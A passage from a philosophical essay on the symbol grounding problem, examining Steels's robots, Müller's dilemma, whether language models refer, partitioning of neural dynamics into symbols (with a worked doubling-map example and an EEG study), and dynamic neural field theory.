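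Steels conceded in the same discussion that some machinery is innate, such as a memory that links words and categories in both directions. The experimenters also supplied the rules of the game, the ability to point and the shared aim of succeeding. None of this gives the robots the meaning of "wabado", so the charge that the meanings were built in seems too strong. A stronger objection comes from Steels's own account of meaning, in which something is meaningful if it matters, for instance to survival. He says that the problem is solved only if we understand how individuals choose the meanings they find worthwhile, but the robots distinguish colours because the experimenters have them play a game about colours. In the abstract of a later talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem* (2012), Steels says that some aspects of the problem are solved and others are not.

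Other roboticists have taken Steels's two kinds of symbol as evidence that Harnad asked the wrong question. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, say that the problem still has no clear solution, partly because it is ill-posed. It starts with c-symbols that a designer has put into a machine and must then connect to the world, whereas human symbols are social and change all the time. This is a good reason for roboticists to start somewhere else, but it doesn't dissolve the problem, because one can still ask what a word that a whole society shares means to one robot that has learned it.

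### Müller's dilemma

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives a reason to think that no computer could ground its symbols by computing alone. If the symbols a mind computes over already have meaning, the computing cannot explain how they got it, and if they don't, he argues, the system has nothing it could use to give them meaning. So anyone who thinks the mind is a computer must accept that some of its meanings are innate.

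Jerry Fodor held that thinking is computing over a "language of thought", whose simplest symbols refer to things in the world. These symbols must have meanings before anyone can think with them, so they cannot first get their meanings from that thinking. A newborn who thinks only in this way must therefore already have some meaningful symbols.

That seems right, but it only rules out acquiring the meanings *by thinking in that language*. A child could acquire them some other way, such as through the perceptual learning Harnad proposed, and then start to think in symbols. Someone who holds that all mental processes are computations over meaningful symbols can't accept this, but many people who find a language of thought plausible don't hold that view.

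Before Müller can treat a computer's symbols as meaningless, he has to show that a computer can run without meaning. Some philosophers had denied this, arguing that a machine must understand its basic instructions to follow them. Müller answers that a computer no more understands its program than a vending machine understands coins, because the computer's parts just cause one another to change state.

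Müller then asks how such a machine could come to use "gold" to refer to gold. He argues that causal links to the metal are not enough, because each use of the word also has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Drawing on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he says that a speaker's desire to refer to the metal picks it out. A machine with only meaningless symbols has no desires, interests or attention, so it cannot pick out anything. It is worse off than Searle in the Chinese room, who understands English, knows that Chinese is a language and could want to learn it.

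This part of the dilemma would make all reference impossible, yet Müller agrees that people refer to things. A desire to refer to gold is itself about gold, so something must have given the desire its meaning. If that always took another desire, no desire could ever have acquired a meaning. So some state must have come to be about something without help from an earlier state that was already about it. Putnam's point concerns the words people use to talk to one another, and it need not hold for people's internal states.

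Müller also infers too quickly that a machine has no means of grounding its symbols because the symbols themselves are meaningless. A running computer is also a physical system, and if it has a camera, light from a gold ring changes its states. These causal links are not meanings, so an explanation of meaning can rely on them without circularity. It must still identify which of the many links grounds a symbol, but natural selection or learning might settle that without anyone's desire.

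The dilemma is therefore an objection to the view that the mind is *nothing but* a computer. Müller ends by suggesting that minds may be hybrids, in which some parts compute and others are better described as dynamical systems.

His 2015 paper is more practical. He lists five problems that people have called symbol grounding and thinks only two can be solved: how a species could develop meanings, and how to build a system with meanings out of a computer with sensors and motors. He thinks philosophers can't solve either one. He then borrows David Chalmers's distinction between the hard and easy problems of consciousness. The *hard* problem of grounding is how physics gives rise to meaning. Müller thinks this includes the experience of understanding, so it is at least as hard as explaining consciousness. The *easy* problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and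 he recommends working on that.

The advice is sensible for engineers, who can build useful machines without solving the hard problem. But it leaves out the question Harnad asked in 1990, which lies between engineering and the hard problem. He asked what makes a state inside a machine about horses, and mistaken when it responds to a donkey.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière take up this middle question. They complain that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different relations.

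| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movements of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | Two people making sure that they mean the same by "dog" |
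| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | A medical program matching symptoms to its rules about blood infections |

In their view, only referential grounding gets a system off Harnad's merry-go-round. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open how either came to be about anything. They argue that Harnad's own solution has the same problem, because it ties words to sensory images without explaining why an image is *about* the object that caused it.

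They distinguish sensorimotor from referential grounding with an imaginary implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. Engineers use the recordings of millions of people to train a network to predict what comes next in a recording. The network would link the word "coconut" to the look, feel and taste of coconuts, so its sensorimotor grounding would be as good as possible. But it would have dealt only with recordings, and it would still be an open question whether any of its states refer to coconuts.

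The same question arises for language models, which learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Newell and Simon's programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules, whereas a language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with those. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts close together, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way that the word "horse" is. But they still reflect only how words occur with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the numbers can be about anything other than text, and call this the *vector grounding problem*.

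Replacing discrete symbols with continuous quantities therefore does not by itself answer Harnad's argument. The argument began with arbitrary tokens, but a state that varies smoothly and resembles its neighbours in orderly ways can still need something to connect it to the world. So a theory that describes the brain as a continuous dynamical system cannot rely on continuity alone to give the system's states a meaning.

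### Whether language models refer to anything

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophers of mental representation agree on roughly two requirements for a state to refer to something. First, the state must carry causal information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have a history of learning or selection that gave it a function, so that it can fail. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges and evolved because they did so. When one of them fires without an edge, it misrepresents the scene, a kind of mistake that FOTOC could not make.

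Text-only language models have no direct causal contact with coconuts or uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but can still talk about it because they heard of it from others. By the same reasoning, a language model has indirect contact with the world through the people who wrote its training text, since they were in contact with it themselves.

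A function is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can supply one. The model writes several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. They argue that because the truth of an answer depends on the world, the language model acquires the function of saying true things, and a false statement counts as a failure.

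It may not acquire this function, because the rankers reward what they *believe* to be true, and so reward a convincing falsehood as much as a truth. Such training fits "say what is true" and "say what rankers will accept" equally well, just as a network that responds to both gold and fool's gold fits two accounts of what it detects. The case for reference is stronger where the rankers check the facts, because training then favours truths over convincing falsehoods.

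This account conflicts with the zero semantic commitment condition, because people who already understand language help the system by writing the text and ranking the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't see this as a problem, because they ask *whether* a system's states have meaning of their own, not *how* the system acquired it. Children also learn from people who already understand language, and nobody concludes that children's words mean something only to their teachers. That is a good reason to apply the condition to explanations of how meaning first arose, not to use it as a test of whether a particular system has any.

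They argue that, by their test, even CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, does not refer to anything, because its training includes no standard of truth. They also argue that connecting a language model to a robot does not help if the model never learns from the robot's successes and failures. They are more favourable to a simulated agent that explored a virtual room, learned that an object was called a "dax", and earned rewards for picking up a dax when told to.

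Experiments have found that language models recover a good deal about the world from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the numerical codes for some colours and asked it for the codes of others. It did well, which suggests that it had arranged the colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged. Another study compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that simple linear mappings could translate between their internal representations. The match was closer for larger models.

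Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a match amounts to reference. The relations among north, east, south and west stay the same if you rotate the whole compass a quarter turn, so a system that represented only these relations could not identify north. As in the game of strokes and hashes, a structure can fit more than one thing. A match with the structure of colours can help fix what a model's states are about, but only together with the right causes and history.

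Harnad, by contrast, says in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT does not understand, and that it lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding to connect its words to their referents. He suggests that it does so well without this grounding because language itself has regularities that show up in very large amounts of text.

The disagreement is over whether hearsay alone can give a word its reference. A person who has only heard of uranium has seen and handled metal, rocks and many other things, and can understand "a heavy radioactive metal" partly through them. A text-only model has only hearsay, like someone learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. If referring to a thing requires being able to recognize it, or at least the things used to describe it, Harnad is right about such models. But if speakers can pass on a word's reference without passing on any ability to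 recognize the thing, then what is true of "uranium" is also true of every other word. In that case Coelho Mollo and Millière's position is more plausible than Harnad's, provided that training has given the model a standard for whether its outputs are true, and not just for whether people approve of them.

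## Turning continuous neural activity into symbols by partitioning it

Harnad's proposal joins two mechanisms, a network that sorts sensory patterns and a system that combines names. In *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, Atmanspacher and beim Graben discuss an alternative with only one mechanism. On their account, the neural level contains only continuous activity, and a symbol is a label for a whole region of the brain's state space.

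*Contextual emergence* is a relation in which the neural description is necessary but not sufficient for the mental one, and a context has to supply the remaining conditions. Whether this helps with grounding depends largely on where the context comes from.

### From states to labels

The argument starts with a system (*X*, Φ), where *X* is the state space and Φ is the rule that takes each state to the state one time step later. For a brain, a state *x* could be a list of all its neurons' firing rates at one moment. A system that starts at *x* is at Φᵗ(*x*) after *t* steps. Atmanspacher and beim Graben assume that Φ can also run backwards, so every state has a definite past as well as a definite future.

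A partition divides *X* into a finite number of non-overlapping cells that together cover the whole space, and each cell has a label. Partitions often come from measurements. For example, an instrument that reads only "high" or "low" puts all the states with the same reading into one cell. As the system moves through the cells, it produces a sequence of labels. π(*x*) is the whole sequence, past and future, for a system that is now at *x*.

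If the system takes one step and you then write down its sequence, you get the same labels as before, moved one place to the left. Write σ for this shift. Then

π(Φ(*x*)) = σ(π(*x*)), or π∘Φ = σ∘π for short.

This holds because label number *t* is the same on both sides. On the left, it is the label of the cell containing Φᵗ(Φ(*x*)), which is Φᵗ⁺¹(*x*). On the right, it is label number *t* + 1 of the original sequence, which is the label of the same cell. Moving the system and then labeling it therefore gives the same result as labeling it and then shifting the labels.

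Mathematicians call the shifting sequences a *symbolic dynamics*. The shift is trivial, so everything interesting about the system depends on which sequences can occur. The equation holds for every partition, however badly chosen, so it doesn't show that the labels capture anything important.

### Two partitions of one system

A simple example, not taken from Atmanspacher and beim Graben, shows how much the choice of partition matters. Let the states be the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and let Φ(*x*) = 2*x* mod 1. This rule doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.4 goes to 0.8, and 0.8 goes to 0.6. Because 0.2 and 0.7 both go to 0.4, the rule cannot be run backwards, and its label sequences have only a present and a future.

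One partition cuts the states at 1/2 and labels those below the cut 0 and the rest 1. Another labels the middle half, from 1/4 to 3/4, as M and the two outer quarters as O.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, starting at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Label, cut at 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Label, outer or middle | O | O | M | O | M | O |
| State, starting at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
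| Label, cut at 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label, outer or middle | O | O | M | O | M | O |

Cutting at 1/2 yields the binary expansion of the starting state. Call the labels *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The whole part that you drop after the first doubling is exactly *a*₀, so if the next state is *x*₁, then 2*x* = *a*₀ + *x*₁. Dividing by 2 and treating *x*₁ in the same way, and then each later state, gives

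*x* = *a*₀/2 + *a*₁/4 + *a*₂/8 + …

Starting from 0.1, the first ten labels are 0001100110, which is about 0.0996 when read as a binary fraction. Twenty labels determine any starting state to within a millionth. An instrument that only distinguishes the lower half from the upper half would therefore recover the exact starting state if it could run forever.

The partition into outer and middle cells gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same labels forever. Doubling takes *x* and 1 − *x* to another pair that adds up to 1 (or takes both to 0), and the partition gives both members of such a pair the same label. In binary, ignoring states that land exactly on a cut, the label is M when a digit differs from the next one and O when it doesn't. The labels therefore record every change of digit but not the first digit, which can't be recovered however many labels are observed.

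### Generating partitions and stability

A partition is *generating* if its label sequences determine the underlying states uniquely. Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2015) explain this as successive refinement in *Complementary Observables and Non-Boolean Logic Outside Quantum Physics*. One observation places the state in a cell. A second narrows it to the states in that cell that move to the second observed cell, and each further observation can narrow it again. The partition is generating if the remaining region always shrinks to a single point in the end. The cut at 1/2 is generating, but the partition into outer and middle cells is not, because it never separates pairs such as 0.1 and 0.9.

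Atmanspacher and beim Graben want mental states to correspond to cells that remain well defined as the brain's activity changes. They say that under a generating partition, points on the boundaries of cells typically move to other points on boundaries. In the example, the cut at 1/2 has boundaries at 0 and 1/2, and both move to 0, which is also a boundary. The middle half has boundaries at 1/4 and 3/4, and both move to 1/2, which is in the middle of a cell.

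A *Markov partition* is a special kind of generating partition. Under it, the present label contains everything that the labels so far can contribute to predicting the next one. One can then summarize the possible moves in a transition matrix *T*, with a 1 where the system can pass from one cell to another in a single step and a 0 where it cannot. Atmanspacher and beim Graben count two kinds of matrix as stable:

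- A *cyclic* matrix describes a system that stays in its cells or visits them in a fixed order. They give the example of waking and sleeping, with time steps long enough that each always follows the other.
- An *irreducible* matrix describes a system that can get from any cell to any other. They expect this for finer distinctions, such as those between experiences with different contents.

They also ask for *structural stability*, which means that a slight change to Φ leaves the dynamics qualitatively the same. In the example of the ball and the two valleys, slightly more friction makes the ball settle sooner but does not remove a valley. Structural stability matters because there would be little use in naming a mental state that disappeared with every slight change in the brain.

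Their strongest claim is that a generating partition makes the neural and symbolic descriptions topologically equivalent, so that neighbouring states have similar label sequences and vice versa. This can't be quite right for a connected state space. The state 0.5 has the sequence 1000…, while a state just below it has a sequence that begins 0111…, so the two differ from the first label on. The converse does hold in the example, since states whose sequences match for a long time are close together. The exceptions are a negligible fraction of all states, but they are unavoidable, because dividing a continuum into cells must separate some neighbours.

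It is also hard to tell whether a partition is generating. Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest measuring its *dynamical entropy*, the average amount of new information per label, which is at its maximum for a generating partition. But the partition into outer and middle cells, which is not generating, also reaches this maximum. If the starting state is random, its binary digits behave like tosses of a fair coin, and so do the changes from one digit to the next, so both partitions produce one bit per step. In both, any label can follow any other. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell which partition had lost information. The entropy test can therefore rule out some partitions, but it cannot confirm that a partition is generating.

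The difficulty is greater for real brains. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher (2006) write in *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* that generating partitions are known for only a very few invertible systems, and the three they name are all simple mathematical maps. Theorems guarantee Markov partitions for *hyperbolic* systems, in which small differences between states reliably grow in some directions and shrink in others, but not for other systems, and nobody has shown that the brain is hyperbolic.

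Generating partitions are also not unique. Cutting the doubling example into four quarters also recovers every state, as does any finer partition that keeps the cut at 1/2. Requiring a generating partition therefore doesn't determine whether the system has two symbols or four. beim Graben and Atmanspacher can reply that generating partitions are always *compatible*, meaning they contain the same information in the long run. Partitions that are not generating can be incompatible. In their example, the states fill a square and never move, so someone who records only whether a state is on the left or right will never learn whether it is at the top or bottom, and vice versa. They suspect that psychology is so fragmented partly because its categories come from partitions like these.

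Generating partitions are compatible, so the choice among them does not affect the total information, but that is not enough for a theory of symbols. With labels for only two halves, you need two successive labels to work out which quarter a state is in. If the labels are supposed to be mental states, a mind with two of them differs from a mind with four, even if one can translate between their complete histories.

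Generating partitions are also in some tension with the way concepts work. A concept such as "horse" is useful because it leaves out most differences between one horse and another, and presumably between one brain state and another. A single label in a generating partition also leaves out differences, but the whole sequence of labels preserves them all. If mental states came from such a partition, two different neural states could never belong to the same mental history. Every detail of a brain's activity would eventually affect its owner's mental life, or would already have done so, and it is hard to see why that should be true.

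### What the neural description leaves open

*Contextual Emergence in the Description of Properties* (Bishop and Atmanspacher, 2006) classifies relations between levels of description by the conditions the lower level provides for the higher.

| Relation | Lower level necessary? | Lower level sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Yes | Yes |
| Contextual emergence | Yes | No |
| Supervenience | No | Yes |
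| Radical emergence | No | No |

Temperature is the standard example of contextual emergence. In *Contextual Emergence from Physics to Cognitive Neuroscience*, Atmanspacher (2007) argues that a gas's temperature can be identified with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, as textbooks often do, only when there are very many molecules in thermal equilibrium. Equilibrium is a thermodynamic concept, and two bodies that are each in equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other. He argues that the mechanics of the molecules does not contain this concept. Physicists can derive temperature rigorously once they add it, as a condition that the statistical states must be stable against small disturbances.

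Atmanspacher and beim Graben treat mental states in the same way. A purely neural description does not single out the distinction between waking and sleeping, so someone has to choose it. The dynamics of the brain then determine whether that distinction corresponds to a stable partition. Contextual emergence therefore differs from reduction, in which the neural description would be enough.

Although the table makes supervenience and contextual emergence seem incompatible, both can be true of the brain, and Atmanspacher and beim Graben regard them as complementary. Supervenience is a claim about what fixes a person's mental state. If the mental supervenes on the neural, there can be no mental difference without a neural one, although many neural states may realize the same mental state. Contextual emergence is about what one needs to derive one description from another. In the doubling example,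 the number *x* completely fixes whether the label is O or M, but nothing about doubling gives anyone a reason to draw those cells.

In *Generalized Quantum Theory, Contextual Emergence and Non-Hierarchic Alternatives*, the physicist Hartmann Römer (2015) doubts that the comparison with temperature applies to minds. Römer points out that thermodynamics is a complete theory in its own right, with well-defined states and quantities, whereas nobody has a comprehensive list of mental states or knows the laws by which they change. Researchers can describe a few mental quantities exactly, but they choose these with so much attention to the brain that reduction becomes "almost tautological". Römer also has the impression that a small neural change sometimes accompanies a large mental one, which would make it unclear what stability requires.

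Others have since extended contextual emergence to many sciences, most fully in a 2022 book by Bishop, Silberstein and Pexton. In *Book Review of Emergence in Context*, the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings welcomes the concept but finds the chapter on biology and neuroscience "lightly and selectively cited" and suspects that the case from physics is stronger. Her doubts about neuroscience make it important to test the method on a real brain.

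### Two states in an epileptic's brain waves

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann made the most direct attempt in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2009). They looked for mental states in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The EEG came from one patient with petit-mal epilepsy, which causes frequent seizures that last several seconds and leave the patient unresponsive. This was a sensible choice because they could expect two clearly different states and many switches between them.

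They had 89 minutes of recording from 19 electrodes, sampled 250 times a second, and kept 71 minutes after removing disturbances. No general method exists for finding partitions that make the label sequence Markov, so they looked for *metastable* states, which a system leaves only rarely. Their method had four steps:

1. Treat the 19 voltages at each moment as a point in a 19-dimensional space. Divide the points in half along the direction in which they vary most, then divide each half in the same way, and so on for 15 rounds. This produced 32,768 small cells, or microstates, with 32 or 33 points in each.
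2. Count how often the recording passes from each microstate to each other one, counting forwards and backwards in time, and turn the counts into a matrix of probabilities.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ … of the matrix, in descending order. Each corresponds to a timescale *T*(*k*) = −1/log|λₖ|, which measures how many steps a pattern of activity takes to die away. The number of large-scale states, or macrostates, is the *k* above 1 for which *T*(*k*)/*T*(*k* + 1) is greatest.
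4. Group the microstates into that many macrostates, so that the system seldom passes from one group to another.

For example, if λ₂ = 0.99 and λ₃ = 0.9, the timescales are about 99.5 and 9.5 steps. Their ratio of 10.5 would be good evidence of two macrostates, because switching between them is slow and all other changes are fast. Allefeld and colleagues first tested the method on a noisy simulated system with four attractors, and it found all four.

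On the EEG, the method first found three macrostates, with a ratio of 2.15. One of them contained about 99 percent of the data. During seizures, the recording switched rapidly among all three, following the rapid waves typical of such seizures. The researchers concluded that the voltages were a poor choice of state space, because brain waves rise and fall even when nothing else is changing. They replaced each set of voltages with a measure of the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation at that moment.

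The method then found two macrostates, with a clearer ratio of 4.23. One matched the normal EEG, and the other matched the seizures except for what the researchers call "short relapses". When they removed strength and kept only direction, the best ratio fell to 1.21, and they could no longer identify adequate macrostates. The method had therefore distinguished the states mainly by the strength of the brain waves.

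This is a real result, because the algorithm was not given the seizure times and could have failed to find a gap between the timescales. But the researchers changed the state space after their first attempt did not produce the two states they expected, so their knowledge of the patient's condition influenced the partition. They also compared the macrostates with seizures visible in the same recording, not with a separate test of whether the patient was responding. In *Contextual emergence of mental states*, Atmanspacher (2015) later described "perfect agreement" between the partition and the normal and epileptic states, a stronger claim than the original paper supports.

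The study also doesn't show that the partition was generating. Two labels that change only when a seizure starts or stops are unlikely to determine the exact voltages at 19 electrodes, let alone the state of every neuron. Waking and sleeping probably have no generating partition either, since Atmanspacher and beim Graben say that dynamics which settle into a fixed state or a regular cycle have none. They accept partitions of such dynamics as stable, but the claim that the symbols faithfully represent the underlying dynamics doesn't apply to partitions that aren't generating, so neither of their clearest examples of mental states supports it.

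### Similarity, composition and edible oranges

Being awake and having a seizure are conditions of the whole brain, and neither is *about* anything in the way a thought can be about a horse. Atmanspacher and beim Graben say that representing content requires more than a stable partition, and discuss several further constraints.

Neural states that represent the same content should be similar in some respect, and similar contents should belong to neighbouring regions of the state space. Representations should also be *compositional*, so that the meaning of a complex symbol depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are combined. Atmanspacher and beim Graben identify the constituents of the language with the label sequences that the dynamics allows. For example, a system that never produces two 1s in a row has a simple rule of grammar.

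Such a rule determines which labels may follow which, but not what a combination means. A brain that passes from a "horse" cell to a "stripes" cell has been in two successive states, which isn't yet the thought of a zebra. The labels also don't meet Harnad's definition of a symbol system, because no explicit rule operates on them. In the doubling example, the exact state determines what comes next, and the label 0 gives no information about whether the next label is 0 or 1.

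For the contents themselves, Atmanspacher and beim Graben use the *conceptual spaces* of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. The dimensions of such a space are measurable qualities, such as the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Gärdenfors holds that a natural concept is a *convex* region of the space, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. If two shades are orange, for example, so are all the shades between them.

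They then imagine a toy world, taken from work by Steels and a colleague, in which orange objects are edible and nothing else is. An agent there can survive with just two cells, "orange" and "non-orange". Survival therefore provides the context that selects the partition. On this account, grounding means dividing a conceptual space according to practical goals.

The example only partly fits Gärdenfors's criterion, because "non-orange" is not convex. Pure red and pure yellow are both non-orange, but the colour halfway between them is orange. This matters little if "non-orange" is just everything the agent ignores, but it shows that a partition is not the same as a set of natural concepts, because a partition must assign every point to a region.

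Survival also does not fully determine the partition or what its labels mean. An agent that distinguished orange, red and blue would survive just as well as one with two cells. Because all and only the orange things are edible, survival does not settle whether the label means "orange" or "edible", much as a network's responses can fit both "gold" and "gold or fool's gold".

Even so, the toy world adds something that the mathematics of partitions lacks, which is a way for the agent to be wrong. An agent that takes a grey stone for an orange in poor light goes hungry, and this counts as a mistake without anyone outside interpreting the label. If the agent's ancestors survived because their "orange" state guided them to food, the state has the kind of function that Coelho Mollo and Millière require for reference.

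Natural selection, not the stability of the neural dynamics, grounds the concepts. Atmanspacher and beim Graben say that concepts are static from the neural point of view, because they are the cells of a partition. The stability that matters for grounding is that of a population of agents who try out different partitions and copy the successful ones, as in Steels's experiments with robots that invent colour words. The two kinds of stability may favour different partitions. If survival selected cells that the neural dynamics blurred, the resulting concept would, under the theory, be both grounded and badly defined.

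### Is the account circular?

If someone must first specify the mental states, a theory of how they emerge from neural states seems to assume what it should explain. Atmanspacher answers that the construction is "self-consistent". The mental level supplies a context, which sets a stability condition for the neural level, and the stable partition cells found there define the mental states precisely.

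The process can also fail, so it is not merely circular. Researchers might start with a plausible distinction between two moods and find that the neural dynamics quickly mixes the corresponding cells of the partition. Atmanspacher (2007) says this would be a very strong argument against the distinction, which might rest on a prejudice. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher accept that the initial partition is chosen subjectively, but hold that the dynamics provides an objective way to find a proper one.

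That is a good defence of a scientific method. Doctors knew about seizures long before Allefeld and colleagues analysed their recording, and it is reasonable to use that knowledge to decide what to look for. The objective part is weaker than it sounds, since there may be several generating partitions, but an investigation can still refine a rough concept.

Partitioning neural activity into symbols does not answer Harnad, who asked for meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. A researcher who chooses to distinguish waking from sleeping already understands both words, and the labels get their meanings from that understanding. Atmanspacher says that contextual emergence primarily relates levels of description, not levels of nature. People were awake and asleep before anyone described their brains, so a relation between descriptions cannot have given them those states. The toy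 world avoids this problem because hunger determines the partition whether or not anyone is watching, but the mathematical results and the EEG study do not depend on anything like hunger.

### Magnetic snakes and true believers

A later paper, *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2014), defends the observer's role instead of trying to remove it. Its main example is a magnetic surface swimmer. Physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed a snake-like structure that pumped water from both ends. When the physicists added a plastic bead, it could become the snake's "head", and the snake then swam, picking up more spheres and going faster as it grew.

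It is very tempting to say that the snake is hungry and is hunting, even for someone who understands the physics completely. Dennett calls predicting behaviour in this way the *intentional stance*. beim Graben arranges the systems it might apply to in a hierarchy, in which each level is necessary for the next and a stability condition supplies what is missing:

- Some physical systems are kept away from equilibrium by a supply of energy, which they use up as they form patterns.
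- Some of these are *intentional systems*, whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts. The added condition is that they find the most efficient way to use up the energy, which beim Graben treats as a kind of rationality. The snakes belong here.
- Some intentional systems are *true believers*, which really have beliefs and desires. The added condition is that describing them in this way remains valid when observers change places.

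A true believer must be able to apply the intentional stance to itself, and any system it can treat as having beliefs must be able to treat it the same way. A printed page fails this test even if every reader agrees on what it means, because the page can't interpret its readers. A snake of nickel spheres fails for the same reason. From this, beim Graben concludes that true believers are "real observers".

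This position is more careful than saying that meaning is whatever an observer decides. But attributing a belief to someone already requires a state with content. If having beliefs requires the ability to attribute them, the account can identify a community of believers, but it doesn't explain how any of them first came to have a state that was about something. It also seems to exclude too much, since a dog that expects its dinner but never considers what anyone believes would not be a true believer. Neither would the orange-eater in the toy world, whose symbols Atmanspacher and beim Graben had treated as grounded.

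If Dennett is right that there is no intrinsic meaning to explain, the circularity is harmless, but then his view, rather than the partitioning, dissolves the symbol grounding problem.

### Labels without a world

If researchers overcame the practical difficulties and found a generating partition of someone's neural states, they could work out the person's exact neural state from a long enough sequence of labels. They would still not know what any of the labels was about. The labels 0 and 1 in the doubling example are completely stable, but they are not about anything. They only record which half of the range a number is in, much as the symbols of Taddeo and Floridi's robot stood only for its own internal states.

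This is because the argument begins with neural states alone. *X* contains neural states, and Φ maps neural states to neural states, so the system doesn't include horses. A brain that had only dreamed of horses could have the same partition and the same labels as one that had seen them. Atmanspacher and beim Graben agree with Harnad that symbols must represent things in the surroundings of an agent with senses and limbs, but their equations don't include those surroundings.

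Adding sensory input changes the mathematics. In (*X*, Φ), the present state alone determines the next one, whereas in a brain with working senses, light from a horse can change what happens next. The same neural state can then have many different futures, so π(*x*) is no longer a single sequence. Including the surroundings in *X* would restore the single sequence, but the cells would then divide up states of the brain and the world together, and a label for such a cell would no longer be a symbol inside the brain. A dynamical account of grounding therefore needs to describe neural activity that changes with sensory input yet remains stable enough to stand for something.

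## Neural fields that stay connected to the senses

Dynamic field theory describes neural activity that changes with sensory input but can outlast it. Gregor Schöner of Ruhr University Bochum and his colleagues developed the theory from research on movement, including how infants reach for things. A person reaching for a cup has to stay on course even if their arm is jolted, and Schöner thinks that thoughts need the same kind of stability. His theory includes mental representations, which some other theorists of perception and action reject. Because these representations always stay connected to the senses and muscles, he denies that grounding them is a separate problem.

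### The field equation

A *field* describes the activity of a population of neurons. It assigns an activation *u*(*x*, *t*) to each value *x* of some feature at each time *t*. The feature could be hue, position in the visual scene or the direction of a hand movement. Schöner (2022), in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*, gives this equation for how the activation changes:

τ ∂*u*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*u*(*x*, *t*) + *h* + *s*(*x*, *t*) + ∫ *w*(*x* − *x*′) σ(*u*(*x*′, *t*)) d*x*′

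- τ sets the speed of change. It is about 10 milliseconds, a value taken from the membranes of nerve cells.
- −*u* makes the activation settle at the sum of the other terms, because it pulls down activation above that sum and lets activation below it rise.
- *h* is the resting level, a negative number at which the activation settles when nothing else affects it.
- *s* is the input from the senses or from other fields.
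- The integral is the lateral interaction, the combined effect on *x* of every place *x*′ in the same field. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as activation passes zero, so only sufficiently active places have an effect. The function *w* is positive for places close to *x* and negative for distant ones, so neighbours excite each other and distant places inhibit each other.

### How a peak forms, persists and vanishes

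A single small group of neurons shows what the interaction does. Suppose *h* is −5 and the group adds 3 to its own activation whenever *u* is above zero and nothing otherwise. It can then settle in an "off" state at *u* = *s* − 5, if that is below zero, or in an "on" state at *u* = *s* − 2, if that is above zero.

| Input *s* | Off state | On state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | none |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
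| 6 | none | 4 |

If the input rises slowly from 0, the group stays off until *s* reaches 5, where the off state disappears and the activation jumps to 3. Schöner calls this the *detection instability*. If the input then falls, the group stays on until *s* drops to 2, which is the *reverse detection instability*. Between 2 and 5, the group's state depends on its history. If the group added 6 to its own activation instead of 3, it would stay on even without input, and this sustained activation is a standard model of working memory.

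In a whole field, neighbouring places keep each other active while inhibition stops the activity from spreading. This produces a *self-stabilized peak*, a hump of activation above zero at one value of the feature. If a stimulus gradually changes, the peak follows it. If two stimuli compete and the inhibition is strong, only one peak survives. A peak vanishes when its input becomes too weak or another field inhibits it strongly enough.

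A field can form a stable peak at any value of its feature, unlike the ball rolling between two valleys, which had only two attractors. The detection instability also turns a continuous change into a definite event, without requiring a researcher to partition the state space.

### Why a peak's position carries content

A peak for blue and a peak for red can have the same height and shape, because these depend mostly on the interaction within the field. The peaks differ in position, which matters because of the connections. Blue light excites one part of the field and red light another, and each part has its own effects on other fields and eventually on movement. Crossing the incoming connections would make a peak in the "blue" part carry information about red. The neurons for similar hues need not lie side by side in the brain, as long as they excite each other.

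A field can cover only a few features at once. With 100 neurons per dimension, a field for every combination of orientation, colour, texture, direction of movement and two-dimensional position would need 100⁶ = 10¹² neurons, more than a human brain contains. Schöner therefore uses several smaller fields that all include position. Peaks for "blue" and "tall" belong to the same object if they are at the same position.

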